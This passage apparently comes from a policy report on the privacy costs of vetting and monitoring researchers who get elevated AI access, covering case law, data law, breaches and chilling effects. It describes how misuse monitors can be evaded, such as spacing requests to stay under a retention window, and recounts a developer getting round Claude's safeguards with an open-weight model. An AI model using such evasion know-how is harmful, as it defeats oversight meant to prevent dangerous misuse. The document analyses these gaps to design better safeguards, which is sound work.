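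Appeals matter even more if hosts share their exclusion lists, as Feldman and colleagues suggest, because one company's mistake could then shut a researcher out of every major tool. A host should add a name to the shared list only after the researcher has lost an appeal or missed the deadline to file one.

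## What continuous evaluation costs researchers in privacy

An appeal can help a researcher whom a company wrongly suspects, but continuous evaluation also has drawbacks for researchers who never set off an alert. Checks on the person mainly affect their personal records, which they may have to disclose. Monitoring how they use the AI mainly affects their work, because the company may store their unpublished research and some may avoid certain questions if someone could be watching. Thieves may steal the data stored from either kind of evaluation.

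### Personal records and NASA v. Nelson

The best-known US case on background checks for scientists came from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs for NASA. NASA had investigated its own civil servants since 1958, but it did not investigate contract employees at the laboratory until a 2004 presidential order extended the checks to them. When the laboratory began applying the rule in 2007, Caltech decided to dismiss anyone who refused. A group of scientists, engineers and administrative staff sued. According to EPIC's *NASA v. Nelson*, a case history by a privacy group that supported them in court, their posts were "low risk" and involved no classified material.

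By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, it concerned two sets of questions. The government used one form to ask staff about treatment or counselling for recent illegal drug use, and another to ask references, employers and landlords for "any adverse information", which could cover someone's finances, drinking or mental stability. The staff argued that the Constitution protects a right to keep such matters private, often called informational privacy. They also argued that the Privacy Act, which restricts how federal agencies disclose personal records, wouldn't protect their answers from a data breach.

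In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson* (2011), all eight justices who took part ruled for NASA. Six of them assumed that a right to informational privacy exists, without deciding whether it does or how far it would reach. They held that it wouldn't stop the government from asking reasonable questions in an employment background check if the Privacy Act protected the answers from public disclosure, despite the fear of a breach. Justices Scalia and Thomas thought there was no such right and, as SCOTUSblog reports, wanted the Court to say so.

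Researchers who want elevated AI access probably couldn't use this right against a company, even if the Court recognised it, because the Constitution mainly restricts governments. The ruling also doesn't show that a company's checks would be reasonable. The six justices relied partly on the Privacy Act, which binds federal agencies but not AI companies. They also considered a single investigation, so they didn't decide whether constant automated searches would be acceptable. A federal body that vetted researchers for all the companies would have to follow the Privacy Act, which is another argument for having one.

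### What the law lets a company check repeatedly

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports that a company buys from credit and background-check agencies. The agencies may supply these reports only for certain purposes, such as employment. An AI company is usually not the researcher's employer, so it would be safest to get the researcher's written permission. That permission might last a long time, since the Federal Trade Commission tells employers that one authorisation can cover checks throughout someone's employment if they state this clearly on the form.

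The Act therefore restricts continuous checks but doesn't prevent them. A company that cut off a researcher because of a report would probably have to tell the researcher and name the agency, and the researcher could then get a free copy and dispute any errors. Agencies generally can't report arrests more than seven years old, although they can report convictions of any age. But the Act doesn't cover searches the company does itself, such as searches of public court records, so a company could avoid many of these duties by not using an agency.

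European law is much stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, must collect no more than it needs, and must delete the data when the need ends. It can process records of criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it, and the person's consent isn't enough by itself. No obvious law authorises an AI company to keep checking virologists for convictions, so a company probably couldn't copy US continuous vetting in Europe.

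The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can sometimes make such decisions under a contract or with explicit consent, but must then let the person ask for human review and contest the result. It is unclear whether losing access to an AI model counts as a significant effect. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to an AI company if its reviewers nearly always followed the software's risk score.

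A company with customers in Boston and Paris could end up vetting the Boston researchers more closely. It could avoid this by limiting its checks everywhere to employment, the project and use of the account. Leaving debts and old arrests out of the checks would make them only slightly less effective, because both are weak signals of misuse.

### Unpublished research

Many scientists may care less about the privacy of their personal records than that of their prompts, which can contain an idea for a paper, unpublished data or a sequence they hope to patent. Scientists get most of the credit for a finding by publishing it first, so a leak could lose them credit for years of work. They have always worried about rival laboratories, and AI companies could now be among those rivals, since one opened a laboratory in 2026.

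On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's biology research group and laboratory. It also announced that Claude had found an enzyme system with DNA repeats resembling those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and hadn't yet published.

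The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* that the team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years and given them important findings about the enzymes. In a later interview with the agency, published in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre said Claude could also reach his project files on Google Drive and his Slack messages through extensions. He described the overlap as the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar proteins.

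Mestre worried that "this information was used to train future versions of the models", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). But he told the Turkish agency that he couldn't say whether Claude had drawn on his work. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

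Anthropic responded that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The company said it knew of no earlier published work describing the system.

Claude could well have found the system independently. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said, "Many of us know about these systems", and Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. If several groups had noticed the pattern, software searching a large DNA database could have found it too. But Mestre cannot check Anthropic's denial. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he said he would stop using Claude altogether.

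The dispute is about training, and none of these accounts connects it to elevated access or safety monitoring. It still matters for monitoring because scientists must leave sensitive work in storage that the company may control. An independent auditor could help by checking who has opened stored conversations, which Anthropic records in a log that it says its reviewers can't alter. The auditor could do this without reading anyone's research, but would need other records to establish what Anthropic had used for training.

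Academic laboratories may also get weaker protection than drug companies. OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, but its enterprise privacy arrangements don't automatically cover the academic plan for GPT-Rosalind. Approval to use the model doesn't include zero data retention either. A university laboratory has to check which terms apply before it uploads anything confidential.

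### Theft

In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records from the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most federal background investigations. The agency counted 21.5 million people in the stolen files. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and the rest were mostly applicants' spouses and partners. The hackers also took about 5.6 million people's fingerprints. Many files contained the questionnaires in which applicants describe their debts, drug use, foreign contacts and mental health treatment.

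The Jet Propulsion Laboratory staff had warned the Supreme Court about breaches four years before the 2015 breach. EPIC reports that in 2012 NASA notified Robert Nelson, after whom the case is named, and many others that a thief had taken an unencrypted laptop holding their personal information.

The victims of the 2015 breach received little compensation. A federal court dismissed two lawsuits in 2017, ruling that the theft of people's data alone didn't give them the right to sue. An appeals court revived part of the litigation in 2019, and the case settled for $63 million in 2022. That is less than $3 for each person in the stolen files, though only people who could show a loss could claim.

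The breach was so large partly because the government kept the records for so long. It said the hackers had very probably taken the information of anyone who had gone through an investigation since 2000. If a data store has a 1% chance of a breach each year, a file kept for 15 years has about a 14% chance of being in a breach, while a prompt kept for 30 days has a chance of only about 0.08%. A researcher who used the model throughout those 15 years would still have about a 14% chance of having some prompts stolen, because the store would always hold the latest month of prompts, but the thief would get only that month instead of all 15 years.

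An AI company's files on vetted researchers would be smaller than the government's, but they could be very useful to an attacker. They would show who works on dangerous pathogens and which accounts have the fewest safeguards. If they also listed debts and arrests, they would suggest whom to bribe or blackmail. Collecting these records to prevent misuse could therefore make misuse easier if someone stole them.

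### Self-censorship

The evidence on whether monitoring changes what people look up comes mostly from the general public. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on how he measured the drop. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar effect on Google searches across 41 countries. The effect was strongest for terms that people considered sensitive both personally and to the government. Some of the lost searches were about health, so people seem to have avoided useful information as well as suspicious topics.

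These people had suddenly learned of secret surveillance, and most could stop reading about terrorism without losing anything. Approved researchers know about the monitoring from the start and need the model for their work, so they will probably keep asking about their approved projects. They are more likely to avoid questions just outside those projects, which monitoring software may flag. That could still be a serious loss, because new projects often start with such questions.

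Joanna Kempner's *The Chilling Effect* (2008) is more relevant because it studied scientists. Kempner surveyed 82 researchers whose federal grants critics had publicly attacked as a waste of money, although none lost funding. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter had dropped entire topics. About 10% said the controversy had made them more committed to the research. A private question from an AI company is much milder than a public attack, so these figures probably overstate the effect of monitoring. But if researchers also learned to avoid certain words in their prompts, honest requests would start to look evasive and the company would find it harder to recognise bad ones.

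Vetting doesn't seem to have driven scientists out of research on dangerous pathogens. Dias and colleagues found that after the US tightened its laws, this research became more expensive, but more people published on anthrax and Ebola. However, authors entered and left the field faster than in a comparison field, and funding grew so much in those years that it could have hidden a deterrent effect.

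Some people switch to another model. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer describes trying to fix a security flaw in a product when Claude's safeguards intervened. Elevated access required showing identity documents and giving up exemptions from data retention. The developer objected to both and fixed the flaw with an open-weight model instead. This is one angry account, but a malicious user could make the same switch. Strict monitoring may drive away some honest users without stopping malicious ones, at least where open-weight models are good enough for the task.

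### Ways to lower the cost

Companies can reduce most of these costs, but some protections also make misuse harder to detect.

| Protection | What stays exposed | What it costs in detection |
|---|---|---|
| A third party holds identity documents | The third party's files | Almost nothing |
| The company limits what it uses data for | Everything it stores, if someone steals it or breaks the rules | Nothing, if safety work is allowed |
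| The company deletes data after a fixed period | Recent and flagged data | Misuse spread over a longer period |
| The customer stores the prompts | Prompts, to the customer's own staff | Cases the customer ignores |
| Nobody stores the prompts | Whatever the company checks in real time | Most patterns across several requests |
| The institution confirms facts without sharing records | The institution's own files | Whatever it misses or keeps quiet |

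Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona, to check identity documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the document and selfie, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them. Anthropic promises to use them only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, not for training. Persona may also use them to improve its fraud prevention. Depending on the method, the stored data can include a "facial geometry template", which Techzine notes is biometric data in some jurisdictions.

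Using a third party keeps the documents away from most of the AI company's staff, but it doesn't remove the risk of theft. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that an attack on one of its contractors might have exposed identity photos that about 70,000 users had submitted in appeals about their age. A company could reduce this risk by deleting the images soon after the check and keeping only the result. It would have to ask for the document again if it later doubted the result, but that seems a small drawback.

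Purpose limits probably offer the best tradeoff, because a company can promise not to train on prompts or show them to its own scientists without losing anything it needs for detection. But customers can't see whether it keeps the promise. Mestre told the Turkish agency that he wants clear retention rules, explicit consent in place of vague defaults, and a firm separation between training data and the data a model processes while working for a user. He also wants researchers to be able to audit which connected services an AI agent can reach. That control would have limited his own exposure whatever Anthropic did with its transcripts.

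A patient user can exploit deletion dates. Suppose software flags an account when the stored text includes five related requests, and a malicious researcher sends one every ten days. A 30-day store would never hold more than four of them, while a 90-day store would hold at least nine. The company could delete the text after 30 days but keep a brief note of each suspicious request for a year. Its software could then connect the requests, although a reviewer couldn't read the old ones. A thief could also steal the notes, which would amount to a list of researchers under mild suspicion, nearly all of them innocent.

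Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of recent traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and sends any flags to the customer without requiring any Anthropic employee to read anything. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries such as banking, and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

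This protects a university's research from the AI company, but the university would also receive the evidence of misuse and might prefer to deal with it quietly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers also have to find staff to deal with the alerts, which may be hard for a small college. The article adds that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window, so outsiders can't judge how much misuse someone could hide by spacing out requests. A company could require customers to report how they resolved each serious flag, without sending the prompts.

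Customer-held storage may also leave individual researchers worse off. A postdoc in a dispute with a supervisor over credit might prefer to have prompts stored on Anthropic's servers, because the university, and perhaps the supervisor, could get at logs the university holds. Universities would need rules on who can open the logs, ideally excluding anyone in the researcher's department.

Zero data retention protects research best but weakens detection the most. While they wait for the new storage system, eligible customers can use Anthropic's Fable models without retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check every request, and the company can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it. The exemption doesn't cover Mythos, so it doesn't help biologists with elevated access. Excluding Mythos makes sense for security because that model has fewer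 safeguards to stop a bad request when it arrives, but the exclusion leaves the scientists who ask the most sensitive questions with fewer ways to keep them private.

A university can attest to a researcher's job and need for access without sending the AI company a personnel file, though it is a less reliable source on grievances and misconduct. As a reasonable compromise, the university could keep its records and answer a specific question when the company's monitoring finds something odd. Independent researchers would have to give their records to the company or a background-check firm, or go without elevated access.
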